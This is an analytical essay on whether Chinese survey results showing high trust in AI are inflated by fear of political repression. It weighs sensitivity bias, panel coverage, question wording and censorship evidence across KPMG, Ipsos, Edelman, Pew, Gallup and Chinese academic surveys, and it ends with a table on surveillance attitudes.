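# Measuring what people really think of AI where criticism carries political risk

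## Why survey answers can hide criticism

Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, quotes a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 69 percent of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 percent in the United States. Some of this gap could come from caution, because China's government punishes some kinds of criticism, and people who have learned to be careful in public may also be careful with a pollster. How much of the gap comes from caution matters to anyone who wants AI systems, or international agreements about AI, to follow what people want.

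Political scientists have spent decades trying to learn what citizens of authoritarian states think of their rulers. Most knowledge about the opinions people hide comes from that work, which deals with presidents and ruling parties and rarely with technology.

### One question on a phone

A hypothetical respondent, a woman of about forty in a Chinese provincial city, belongs to an opt-in panel. Its members signed up to answer online surveys, usually for pay, and are not a random sample of the population. She receives a survey on her phone that asks, after some questions about shopping and chatbots, "How much do you trust the government to use AI responsibly?" She can choose a number from 1 to 5 or tick "don't know". The face-recognition cameras in her metro station bother her, and if her sister asked, she would say 2.

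In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (2025), Rory Truex, a Princeton political scientist who runs surveys in China, describes a respondent who clicks a survey link, sees a short disclaimer about her rights and types in her answers. She never learns who the researchers are or whether the government can see what she wrote.

A respondent whose honest answer is 2 can give that answer, raise it to 4, tick "don't know", or close the page, which removes her from the data altogether.

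A respondent's private opinion is what she would tell her sister, and her expressed opinion is what she ticks on the survey. If she ticks 4 while thinking 2, because the true answer could bring punishment or disapproval, she is engaging in preference falsification. The term comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who defined it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). The definition also applies outside dictatorships, and Econlib uses it to describe American students. In confidential interviews with 1,452 students at two universities, 88 percent said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they really did, to get on socially or academically. Having ever done so is a low bar, but the result does show that fear of a professor or of one's friends can be enough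 to make people hide their views.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a paper on revolutions, argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a regime that seems unshakeable can lose its support after a minor event. In *Now out of Never* he applied the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising. This concealment leads others to conceal their views too. The woman with the phone hears few people complain about the cameras, so she may well conclude that hardly anyone else minds them.

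When someone ticks "don't know" on one question but answers others, it is called item non-response. It can be a clue that people are hiding their views, but it is hard to interpret because many people really have no view on how their government uses AI. Truex and Xiaoxiao Shen found that people in many authoritarian countries do not dodge political questions more than people elsewhere, with China as a notable exception. They estimate that roughly 10 percent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in a survey. In China, women, older people, the less educated, those with rural household registration and those outside the Party dodge more often. Among Chinese people born in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the rates are much like those in rich democracies.

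A low "don't know" rate is weaker evidence of honest answers than it seems. If respondents think that declining to praise the government looks like criticism, more fear will lead them to give a favorable 4 or 5 instead of "don't know". The most frightened population could then give very few "don't know" answers.

Sensitivity bias is the error that all this leaves in a survey estimate. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, give it a simple formula. Let π* be the share of people who privately trust the government on AI. Let π be the share who say they do when asked a direct question, meaning one whose answer reveals the respondent's view to the interviewer or platform, and count only those who gave an answer. The bias is

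δ = π − π*

and a positive δ means that the survey overstates trust. If everyone answers, and everyone who trusts the government says so, then δ equals the share who privately distrust it multiplied by the proportion of those people who claim to trust it.

The same degree of caution inflates reported trust more in countries where private trust is lower. Suppose that in each of two countries, half of the people who distrust the government claim to trust it. If 70 percent privately trust the government in the first country, the survey shows 85 percent, which is 15 points too high. If 40 percent do in the second, it shows 70 percent, which is 30 points too high. The survey therefore shows a 15-point gap between the countries when the real gap is 30 points.

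Non-response can also bias a survey, even when nobody lies. In a group of 100 people, 60 trust the government on AI and 40 do not, but ten of the 40 answer "don't know". If the pollster leaves out those ten, reported trust is 60 out of 90, or 67 percent, instead of 60 percent. Falsification and non-response are things respondents do, and sensitivity bias is the error in the percentage that either can cause.

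### Four conditions

When should anyone expect such a fault? Blair and colleagues hold that a respondent's answer suffers from sensitivity bias if, and only if, all of the following are true:

- She has some person or group in mind when she considers her answer. They call this the social referent, and it can be the interviewer, a husband within earshot, the state, or the respondent herself.
- She thinks that the referent could work out her answer, exactly or roughly.
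- She thinks she knows which answer the referent prefers.
- She expects that a different answer would cost her or others something, whether embarrassment, money, prison or violence.

All four concern her beliefs. A survey can be perfectly confidential and still give a biased result if respondents don't believe it is confidential.

The woman with the phone knows she is being asked about the government because the question mentions it. If she were asked whether AI does more good than harm, it would be less clear what she had in mind. She might think of the chatbot that helps her child with homework, or she might still think of the state. Wang, a human rights researcher, points out that AI in China is first of all a state project, with national targets since 2017, so a citizen might reasonably take a general question about AI as a question about policy.

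The best evidence on whether respondents think the government could see their answers comes from Africa. The Afrobarometer, a large face-to-face survey, ends by asking people who they think sent the interviewer. Interviewers say they work for an independent research organisation, yet in the sixth round 38 percent of respondents named the government. In *The autocratic trust bias*, Tannenberg (2017) used that question to compare respondents who suspected government involvement with those who didn't, across more than 140,000 people in 36 countries. In Guinea in 2013, 56 percent of those who thought the government had sent the interviewer said they trusted the president "a lot", against 31 percent of those who believed the survey was independent. In Ghana, which is much more democratic, the difference was 4 percentage points. On politically harmless questions, such as trust in one's neighbours,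 suspicion made no difference in either more or less democratic countries.

Suspicion of the government had little effect on answers unless people also had something to fear, as one would expect if all four conditions have to hold together. Tannenberg notes that almost the same share of people, 46 to 47 percent, suspected the government in Cape Verde and in Sudan, the most and least democratic countries in the 2012 data. Because suspicion was not randomly assigned, people who suspect the government may differ from the rest in ways that the statistical controls miss. Comparing the two groups also cannot show the total amount of concealment, because some of the unsuspicious may have been careful too.

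The preferred answer is the easiest of the four to establish. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), a short item published by the state news agency in September 2026, repeated the 69 percent figure and suggested practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change as the reasons. The woman in the provincial city has probably never seen it, because it is in English and aimed at foreigners. But it leaves little doubt about which answer the authorities prefer, and it would be surprising if the news she does see presented a different view.

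Truex, who has worked in the field for years, writes that he has never personally heard of a Chinese citizen getting into trouble over a survey answer. This is good evidence that the risk is low, but it is a little less reassuring to a respondent who doesn't know his work and lives under a government that does not always announce whom it punishes. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of regimes hiding repression, such as by charging dissidents with invented non-political crimes. Where that happens, a lack of known cases is only partly comforting. The expected harm from a critical answer may be tiny, but so is the reward for candour, because the panel pays the respondent the same whether she answers 2 or 4.

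Blair and colleagues judged all four conditions plausible for questions about support for an authoritarian ruler. They found that most sensitivity biases were under 10 percentage points, but their data also showed people overstating support for such regimes. Questions about the government's use of AI are less directly about the ruler, and questions about AI in general are less direct still. The bias probably shrinks as questions become less direct, but this is a guess.

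### Other reasons for a high score

Concealment is only one way to get a high trust figure, and the others call for different remedies.

People who give favourable answers may mean them. In *Who is afraid of the Chinese state?*, Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang (2018) ran experiments in China using an unobtrusive measure instead of a direct question about trust. They found that participants' good feeling towards the state carried over into their ratings of television. People who only feigned trust would have had little good feeling to carry over. Titova and colleagues, reviewing surveys in autocracies more widely, say that falsification may be less common than scholars have assumed. However, part of their evidence is Truex and Shen's non-response study, in which China is the exception.

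Sincere answers in favor of AI can also reflect fear rather than trust. Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, accepts that Chinese enthusiasm for AI seems real, but argues that among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same to an observer. Someone who rushes to learn a new tool because she fears being left behind may well tick "benefits outweigh risks".

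Some respondents treat the survey as a test. The economist Yasheng Huang raised this problem in *Why democracy still wins* (2013), a reply to Eric X. Li, a venture capitalist who had cited high approval ratings as proof that China's system works. Huang compared asking people to rate their leaders in a country without free speech to a "single-choice exam". He also warned, from his own surveys, that Chinese exams have standard answers and respondents sometimes try to guess the standard answer instead of giving their own. Truex takes the warning seriously and adds that Chinese schools examine pupils on Party ideology.

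Someone who guesses the standard answer may not be concealing a different opinion. Blair and colleagues assume that each person has one true opinion, which the survey answer either matches or misses, but many people have never thought about whether their government uses AI responsibly. If such a person ticks 4 because it looks correct, she is not hiding a lower rating, and a promise of anonymity gives her no reason to change her answer. The number of respondents who do this is unknown, but guessing seems most likely on new or technical subjects like AI.

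Censorship can also shape people's private opinions before anyone surveys them. Wang reports that the Chinese state has censored articles about whether the country is becoming an "AI island", cut off from the rest of the world, although worries about job losses and scams do circulate. A person who has read only permitted arguments can answer honestly and still give an answer she might change after a week of open debate. No method of questioning will correct that, because she isn't hiding any criticism.

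Ordinary faults of sampling and wording can also distort results. Online panels in China overrepresent young, urban and educated people, and often include too many Party members, according to Truex. Some panel members answer surveys more or less for a living and rush through them, and bots are a growing problem. Weighting can adjust the balance between groups that are present but cannot make up for missing groups, and Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs. Young and educated people are the least likely to answer "don't know", so an online AI survey will tend to show few signs of reticence partly because reticent people never joined the panel. Wording matters because "trust", "benefits" and "willing to use" are different things that are easily confused in headlines.

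All of these can affect the same dataset, and researchers can't tell them apart from answers to direct questions. They also can't change whom a respondent fears or what that person wants to hear, but they can use indirect methods, which arrange the questions so that nobody can work out an individual's answer. These methods aim to estimate what a group thinks without revealing what any member thinks. In a list experiment, for example, people report only how many statements on a list they agree with.

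## What AI trust surveys report about China and other countries

The large international surveys of opinion on AI all ask direct questions. Their figures for China differ from one another by more than most estimates of sensitivity bias, and respondents' caution explains little of that difference.

### The surveys that include China

Most of the Chinese figures in circulation come from three surveys. One, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, questioned more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Wang quotes its figures of 69 percent for China and 35 percent for the United States. On AI at work, Qian reports from the same survey that 73 percent of respondents in China were willing to trust what AI systems produce and to share information with them, and that 88 percent used AI intentionally, compared with 52 and 48 percent in the United States.

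The polling company Ipsos asks people in 30 countries whether they agree with a set of statements, and Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reprints the results in its yearly AI Index. In the latest data, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with fewer than 45 percent of Americans. Chinese agreement rose by nine points between 2022 and 2025, less than in Germany (12 points) or France (10), according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026).

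In a November 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 87 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

| Survey | Question | China (%) | US (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, 2024–25 | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69 | 35 | 34 |
| Ipsos, 2025 | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | over 85 | under 45 | over 40 |
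| Edelman, 2025 | Trust AI | 87 | 32 | 55 |
| KPMG, 2024–25 | Willing to trust AI output and share information with AI at work | 73 | 52 | 21 |
| KPMG, 2024–25 | Intentionally use AI | 88 | 48 | 40 |

The gap between China and the United States in trust in AI is 55 points on Edelman's question but 21 points on KPMG's, where the Chinese figure is 14 points lower and the American figure 20 points higher. An American office worker might well accept a chatbot's summary of a meeting and still distrust AI as a force in society. People who compare "trust in AI" in the two countries usually don't mention that the size of the gap depends on which question they use.

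China is also less of an outlier than the comparison with the United States suggests. In Stanford HAI's charts, India and Nigeria rank highest on trust in AI and on its use at work, and Indonesia is among the most optimistic countries in the Ipsos data, as is China. India, Nigeria and Indonesia all hold competitive elections. Japan is among the least optimistic countries. A high figure alone is therefore not evidence that respondents fear their government, and comparing China with Indonesia or India would be a better test of whether fear affects its results.

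### Pew and Gallup in September 2026

Two American polling organisations published AI surveys within a week of each other in September 2026. Each covered 37 countries, but neither is much use for learning what people in China think.

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of more than 50,000 people, conducted between February and June. Respondents expressed both concern and excitement about AI and were pessimistic about jobs and inequality. In the median country, 37 percent were more concerned than excited, and 41 percent felt both equally. In Australia, South Korea and the United States, about seven in ten adults or more expected AI to cause job losses over the next two decades.

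Mainland China is almost certainly not among the 37. For its spring survey, Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries outside the United States, which makes 37 with the United States. The 36 include Turkey, Thailand and Singapore but not China, Russia or any of the Gulf monarchies. This is a pity, because Pew uses national samples and interviews people by telephone, face to face and online, according to the methodology of its *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*. The Chinese figures in the table all come from people who answer surveys on the internet.

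The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that in a Pew survey, a median of 43 percent across seven middle-income countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia and Pakistan, trusted China to regulate AI, against 35 percent for the United States and 34 percent for the European Union. These answers are about China's reputation abroad, which headlines about the survey can obscure. Pew senior researcher Moira Fagan linked them to a general improvement in views of China.

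Gallup's survey with Microsoft will eventually cover 140 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across the first 37, though concern was high in Western countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more people felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. That last figure excludes people who had never heard of AI, about a fifth of the population in the median country.

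Gallup's headline findings don't cover China, but one covers Egypt, an authoritarian state that also punishes criticism. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, suggested that people already living with worry and stress may carry those feelings over to AI. Repression therefore doesn't automatically produce positive answers about AI. Whether people connect AI with the state may matter more, and Egyptians have less reason to do so than people in China.

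Gallup's trust question covers only whether people trust AI to give accurate information, Diego-Rosell told Gault, although trust could also mean believing that AI is safe, fair, protective of privacy or likely to act in one's interests. Some respondents felt positive about AI but did not trust its answers. Unlike a single question about benefits, separate questions about feelings, expected effects and trust can identify such people.

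### Sixteen points between two similar questions

KPMG and Ipsos asked people in China nearly the same question within months of each other, and their results differ by at least 16 points. That is nearly half the gap between China and the United States on KPMG's question.

Corvino and Li (2024), in a study of Beijing students published in *Survey*, note that Ipsos already had China at 78 percent in early 2022. That was nine points above KPMG's later figure, so a burst of enthusiasm between the two surveys can't explain the gap.

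Both companies surveyed people online, but one panel may contain more graduates or more big-city residents than the other. For this to explain the 16-point gap, those groups would have to answer very differently from everyone else. If 85 percent of graduates and 65 percent of everyone else saw more benefits than harm, the result would be 71 percent with a panel of 30 percent graduates and 77 percent with a panel of 60 percent graduates, a difference of only six points.

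Wording probably had a larger effect. KPMG asked about AI, while Ipsos asked about "products and services" that use it, which brings to mind a translation app or a smart speaker more than mass unemployment. KPMG compared benefits with risks, while Ipsos used the milder word "drawbacks". Ipsos also reports agreement with a positive statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them. That tendency could be stronger in China if respondents treat the survey as an exam, as Huang suspected, because agreeing looks like the standard answer.

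The answer options also affect the results. When Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, 41 percent in the median country did so. A survey with a middle option will show fewer favourable answers than one that makes people choose a side, even if respondents hold the same views.

American respondents provide a rough check. The Ipsos figure is also up to ten points higher than KPMG's in the United States, where people have little reason to fear the government when they rate AI products. If asking a different question accounts for about ten points there, it could account for more than half of the difference in China. The rest could come from the panels or from a greater tendency to agree.

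Caution about the state is a poor explanation for why KPMG's figure is lower than Ipsos's. KPMG asked about AI in general, which is closer to government policy than the products Ipsos asked about, so frightened respondents would tend to inflate their answers to KPMG more. Caution may still have raised both figures, and a single pair of questions is weak evidence.

### People the panels miss

People who join an opt-in panel in China need an internet connection, an account that can receive small payments, and the time and willingness to fill in questionnaires. These panels will therefore underrepresent villagers, older people without smartphones and people who dislike giving strangers their opinions. Truex's warnings about online panels apply to AI surveys as much as to political ones.

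Chinese researchers with more resources than a foreign company face similar limits. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, describe two surveys by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. The academy's polling laboratory questioned 4,000 people in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. It wanted to describe adult internet users in 287 larger cities. Those cities have a combined population of 560 million, about 40 percent of China's 1.4 billion people, so the design excluded most of the country.

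The laboratory then picked 20 cities of different sizes and filled quotas, recruiting fixed numbers of people so that the sample matched each city's population on traits such as age. Quotas don't correct for differences between, for example, 60-year-olds who answer online surveys and those who never would.

How much this could change a national figure depends on the opinions of the people the panels miss. Suppose that panels represent 60 percent of Chinese adults, that 85 percent of these see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, and that only 60 percent of the remaining adults do. The national figure would be 75 percent, ten points lower than the survey's, even if no one hid their views. Most of the sensitivity biases that Blair and colleagues found were no larger than about ten points.

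People missing from the surveys may view AI less favourably. In Yang and Zhang's data, people over 35 and people without a degree had less contact with AI products and felt more pressure to keep up with technology. But nobody has asked the villagers, who could be more hopeful than Shanghai residents.

### Enthusiasm, or fear of missing the bus

Qian's point that optimism and fear can look alike applies even when respondents answer honestly and belong in the sample. The argument begins with the reform of state industry in the 1990s. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs, and the north-east was hit hardest. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, in the south, grew almost eightfold in ten years. Officials described the change as inevitable, and people who had lost out, or watched others lose out, learned to blame those who failed to adapt.

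The anthropologist Xiang Biao called the result a "last bus" mentality, the fear that whoever misses the current opportunity will never get another. Qian traces it from the rush to learn English around 2000 to the rush to learn coding in the 2010s. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026, thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones.

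If that is how people feel, someone who would prefer that AI had never arrived can sincerely agree that "AI has more benefits than drawbacks." Qian compares this to calling English "beneficial" because it stands for the future, even if one hardly uses it. Answers about "trust" are even harder to interpret, because a yes could refer to the technology, its output or the opportunities it might bring. Qian also cites a figure of 95 percent for willingness to accept AI in China, and one of 49 percent for the belief that AI will replace jobs. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 44 percent of them accept AI and expect it to take jobs (95 + 49 − 100).

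That overlap shows that people can hold both attitudes at once, but not that one causes the other. A test of that would compare the answers of people who fear being left behind with those of people who don't, to see whether the first group's are more favourable. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences surveys come closest to such a test because they measure optimism and fear with separate statements.

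Yang and Zhang report the results as scores out of 100, calculated from five-point scales. These scores are easy to mistake for percentages. On the usual conversion, where 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100, a score of 60 is an average answer of 3.4. That could mean that 40 percent of people agree by answering 4 and the rest answer 3, or that 80 percent answer 4 and the rest answer 1. The scores are therefore not comparable with the KPMG or Ipsos results. Comparing the two waves with each other is safer.

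Between 2019 and 2023, agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell, while agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points. Agreement with "I am anxious about not keeping up with technological development" also rose substantially. These trends held across age and education groups. Attention to AI topics dropped from 67.5 to 59.8. Fear of being left behind was therefore growing, as Qian's account requires.

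The rest of the data fits this explanation less well. If fear of falling behind were holding up expressed optimism, optimism should have stayed high when that fear rose sharply, but it fell. The groups most worried about falling behind were also not the ones learning most about AI. In 2023, over 60 percent of respondents said they were actively learning about it, most often young people and graduates, while the most worried were older and less educated people.

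One could reply that older and less educated people have given up on catching it. The younger group was also somewhat more worried that AI would take their jobs, a pattern Pew found among 18-to-34-year-olds in Canada, France, Indonesia and elsewhere. Group averages can also hide the link Qian has in mind, since the same graduate may be both keen and frightened. Comparing the optimism of anxious and calm respondents of the same age and education in the academy's data would settle more of this.

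Qian is right about the questions, because respondents given separate statements do report optimism and fear that move in different directions. The stronger suggestion, that much Chinese enthusiasm is disguised fear, has weaker support, and Qian doesn't fully argue for it.

The 2019 and 2023 waves also give some evidence of how cautious respondents were. Agreement that China's AI ranks in the world's top tier fell from about 70 points to about 60, and more people in 2023 than in 2019 thought that Chinese AI couldn't match America's. Neither is the patriotic answer, and people gave both to a state institution. Yang and Zhang describe the change as the public becoming more "rational and objective", and credit the American releases of ChatGPT and Sora. Sora can't have played a part, because OpenAI first showed the video generator in February 2024, seven months after the survey. The fall shows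 that respondents felt free to be unimpressed by Chinese technology, but not that they would feel as free to criticise what the government does with it.

### A thousand students and their WeChat accounts

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua University through "Treehole", an online platform at each university that only current students can enter. These are China's two leading universities, and their students are very unlike the missing villagers.

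Each participant received between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.40 to $2.80) and had to provide an ID for WeChat, the app that most people in China use for messages and payments, to collect it. Students also named their university, and the researchers checked internet addresses to exclude outsiders. These measures kept out bots and repeat responses, but they also gave every respondent a reason to think that somebody could connect the answers to a name, which is one of the conditions for sensitivity bias. The researchers promised anonymity and acknowledge that fear of the security apparatus was difficult to control for.

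Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5 percent disagreed. More men (83 percent) than women (76 percent) agreed. The overall figure is close to the 78 percent Ipsos found for China in 2022, even though the students had a neutral option, which 12 percent chose.

Corvino and Li considered two of their questions political. On these, 85 percent agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 61 percent disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Both results are ones Beijing would welcome. The researchers point out that Americans also support regulation (55 to 82 percent, depending on the poll), so the high Chinese figure does not necessarily reflect fear. The cooperation question is also ambiguous, because someone who thinks AI will be unsafe whatever the two governments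 do would disagree with the statement and be counted as a supporter of cooperation.

Other answers fit less well with China's decision to make AI a national priority. Thirty-five percent of the students favoured a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 percent opposed it. Since 80 percent thought AI would do more good than harm, at least 15 percent must have held that view and also supported a pause (80 + 35 − 100). A survey that asked only about benefits would have counted these students as enthusiasts. American support for a pause was higher, between 51 and 61 percent in polls from 2023.

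Only 17 percent of the students worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race. The students ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics as a cause of extinction.

When the students ranked the risks of AI, however, surveillance or loss of privacy came top, with 27 percent putting it first. The option doesn't mention the government, so the data don't distinguish students who were thinking of state cameras from those who were thinking of shopping apps. It is therefore unclear whether students who had handed over their WeChat IDs were openly criticising the state, as the result seems to suggest in a country with so many government cameras.

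## Limits on criticism of AI in China and their effect on opinion

When the Beijing students ranked the risks of AI, they could put surveillance first without saying who was conducting it, which is riskier to say in public. Chinese censors remove some complaints about AI and leave others alone, and what they remove is a rough guide to the opinions a survey respondent has reason to hide.

### What censors remove

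The best-documented case is that of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who criticised the use of facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. In May 2022 censors deleted her post on Weibo, China's main microblogging site, criticising the blanket surveillance that came with the zero-COVID policy. Two days later, according to *China* (2022), an entry in the case records of the human rights network FORUM-ASIA, she returned to ask the country's highest judicial authorities to pay attention to the privacy risks of big data. That September her more than 400,000 followers found her account empty. Stella Chen of the *South China Morning Post* wrote that it was unclear how or why this had happened.

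Two years later the government proposed a national cyber ID, a state-run login that would replace identity checks by private companies. Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan* reports that the ID was supposed to be optional, but critics feared it would become compulsory and extend surveillance. Lao compared the IDs to "installing monitors to watch everyone's online behavior". USAGM, the American agency that oversees Voice of America, reported that her post had disappeared along with many other negative comments, which people could then find only on foreign platforms. Wang adds that the authorities suspended her account and that state media attacked her.

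Lao kept criticising state surveillance for about five years despite the early deletions. But she is a well-known professor, and a clerk who wrote the same things could not count on the same treatment. Ordinary people's protests also leave less of a record. Wang reports that police questioned a man dressed as a surveillance camera at a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023, and that the public never learned what happened to him.

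Censors have also removed criticism of AI policy that has nothing to do with surveillance. Besides the "AI island" articles, Wang lists pieces that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools and others that warned of worse creative work. The Star's *Where are China’s AI doomers?*, a reprint of a 2026 *New York Times* article, describes online posts about self-driving crashes that attracted wide attention until censors took them down. All of this casts doubt on things the government wants to succeed, such as home-grown AI and driverless cars, without attacking the Party.

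In September 2025 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a two-month campaign against content that stirs up antagonism or spreads pessimism. Within a week, four influencers with tens of millions of followers each had lost their accounts, according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online*. One of them had divided consumers into "Apple people" and "Android people". Platforms also silenced users who promoted "lying flat", which means opting out of the competition for jobs and status. Weeks earlier they had banned Xiao A, a video blogger who usually looked cheerful, slept in internet cafes and ate one cheap takeaway meal a day.

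Nothing in Global Voices' account of the campaign concerns AI. It is only indirectly relevant to opinion about AI, because someone who believes that AI will leave their generation without work and that there is no point in trying holds a view similar to those that platforms removed. It is a guess whether the regulator would also consider these views similar, and people have continued to complain about AI and jobs since the campaign.

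### What people can say

Chan and Fu (2026), in *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders*, interviewed Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer who lost his job along with about 160 colleagues. Fei gave his full name and let a news agency photograph him at home. A translator in Chengdu told Chan and Fu that pay in his trade had fallen by more than half. Neither man blamed the government, and Fei's advice about AI was that "you just have to use it".

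Official bodies also express worry about AI and jobs. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*, reports that the newspaper of the official trade unions warned of 70 million jobs at risk and asked for oversight of algorithms. On 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be careful about how widely and how fast they introduce AI in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson (2026), in *China’s AI Jobs Problem*, describes such an unequivocal official request to slow down as new, although policy as a whole still strongly favours spreading AI. Worry about AI and jobs is therefore close to an approved opinion.

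Courts and arbitrators have publicly sided with workers. Wang cites a court that ruled it illegal for a company to dismiss an employee because AI had taken his job. Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* describes a Beijing arbitration case of December 2025 in which a technology company argued that it could end an employee's contract because AI had changed circumstances so much. The arbitrator replied that such a change must be unforeseeable, like a natural disaster, and that the company had chosen to adopt AI. The company had to pay the employee 791,815 yuan (about $114,000).

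State media praised the decision for giving workers peace of mind. But users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, pointed out that most employees would never go through arbitration, partly because a record of it could hurt their job prospects. They also noted that an employer who lost would only have to pay the severance it already owed. Some complained that Chinese labour law lacked harsher penalties. These comments criticised the law as well as employers, and they stayed online long enough for Stephen G. to collect them.

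Public anger sometimes changes policy. In 2020 a magazine investigation described how delivery apps set time limits so tight that drivers broke traffic rules to meet them. State media joined in the criticism, and in 2021 the government ordered the platforms to loosen the limits. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) describes a case of surveillance by the state itself. The city of Suzhou promoted a "civility code" that scored residents' behaviour, faced large protests, and dropped the code within days.

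It probably helped that the criticism of Suzhou was aimed at a local government. Truex notes that Chinese citizens generally support the central government more than local ones, and that the centre encourages this by presenting itself as virtuous and local officials as corrupt. So complaints about employers, scammers, delivery apps and sometimes a city government are fairly safe, while complaints about national surveillance or national AI strategy are not. The deleted posts about car crashes don't fit this pattern neatly, because they concerned companies' products.

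### Which survey questions are risky

Sensitivity bias should be small in questions about AI and jobs or AI and fraud, because respondents have seen newspapers and officials voice the same concerns. The Chinese figure of 49 percent who expect AI to replace jobs is therefore probably not far below the true share. The bias should be largest in questions about facial recognition, the cyber ID or trust in the government's own use of AI, because people who criticised those things in public lost their posts or accounts.

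International surveys most often ask whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, a question that falls between the safe topics and the sensitive ones. Respondents can answer freely if they are thinking about their jobs, but they have more reason to be careful if they are thinking about the cameras in their metro station. Comparing Chinese and American AI is also partly sensitive. Censors deleted the "AI island" articles, but the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences found many people willing to rate Chinese AI below American AI.

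The questions pollsters leave out also suggest what they consider risky. Radio Free Asia's *Is China's government the most trusted in the world?* reports that Edelman, the firm behind the 87 percent figure for trust in AI, omits certain questions from its Chinese surveys, including whether the government is divisive and whether it and the official media release trustworthy information. In 2023 Edelman also removed some answer options in China and Thailand, without saying which. It said it wanted to avoid causing its respondents or itself to break local laws. Radio Free Asia is funded by the American government and critical of Beijing, but the omissions appear in Edelman's published reports.

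Edelman asked people in China whether they trust AI, which suggests that its lawyers saw no great legal danger in the question. It also asked whether they trust their government, and 89 percent said yes in 2023. A question can evidently pass legal review and still make respondents cautious.

Foreign organisations need government approval to carry out surveys in China, so the questions people would be most afraid to answer honestly are the least likely to be asked. The published figures on AI come mostly from milder questions, so concealment probably distorts them less than it would distort answers about, for example, cameras in the subway.

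Survey answers also differ from posts because they aren't public. Censors may have cared about Lao's words because she had 400,000 followers, and Truex has never heard of anyone getting into trouble over a survey. Respondents may still doubt that a survey is safe. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how WeChat, Weibo and the video app Douyin now use AI systems for much of their censorship, and stresses that China controls private as well as public communication. Someone who receives a survey link on the phone she uses for WeChat may not expect the survey to be more private than her chats.

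### Support for social credit and facial recognition

Public opinion of state surveillance is the closest topic to trust in AI that researchers have studied in detail. The Chinese government runs the surveillance, some of it uses AI, and censors delete criticism of it. One would expect people to dislike it and hide their dislike.

The most studied example is the social credit system, a collection of national and local schemes that reward people and companies for being "trustworthy" and punish those that aren't. By 2018, 43 cities were running pilots. Most pilots shared data between government departments and made little use of advanced algorithms, but a bad record could restrict a person's access to trains, loans or good schools. At least ten local governments had included penalties for protesters or petitioners (people who take their grievances to the authorities).

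Almost 80 percent of citizens supported China's social credit system in opinion surveys, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, found the strongest approval among people who were older, wealthier, better educated or urban. She concluded that these respondents saw the system as a way to make people and businesses behave honestly, and gave less thought to privacy.

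Her explanation is plausible in a country that has had many food and product safety scandals. The pattern is also some evidence against fear as the main cause. Apart from older people, the groups that approved most are those that avoid political questions least in Truex and Shen's data. But well-educated people may be better at spotting the answer the authorities want.

In her 2023 article, Kostka studied the people who don't approve by combining three online surveys her team ran between 2018 and 2020.

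| Technology and country | Opposed (%) | Neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Social credit, China | 2 | 19 |
| COVID contact tracing apps, China | 2 | 17 |
| Facial recognition, China | 9 | 25 |
| COVID contact tracing apps, Germany | 27 | 33 |
| Facial recognition, Germany | 32 | 31 |

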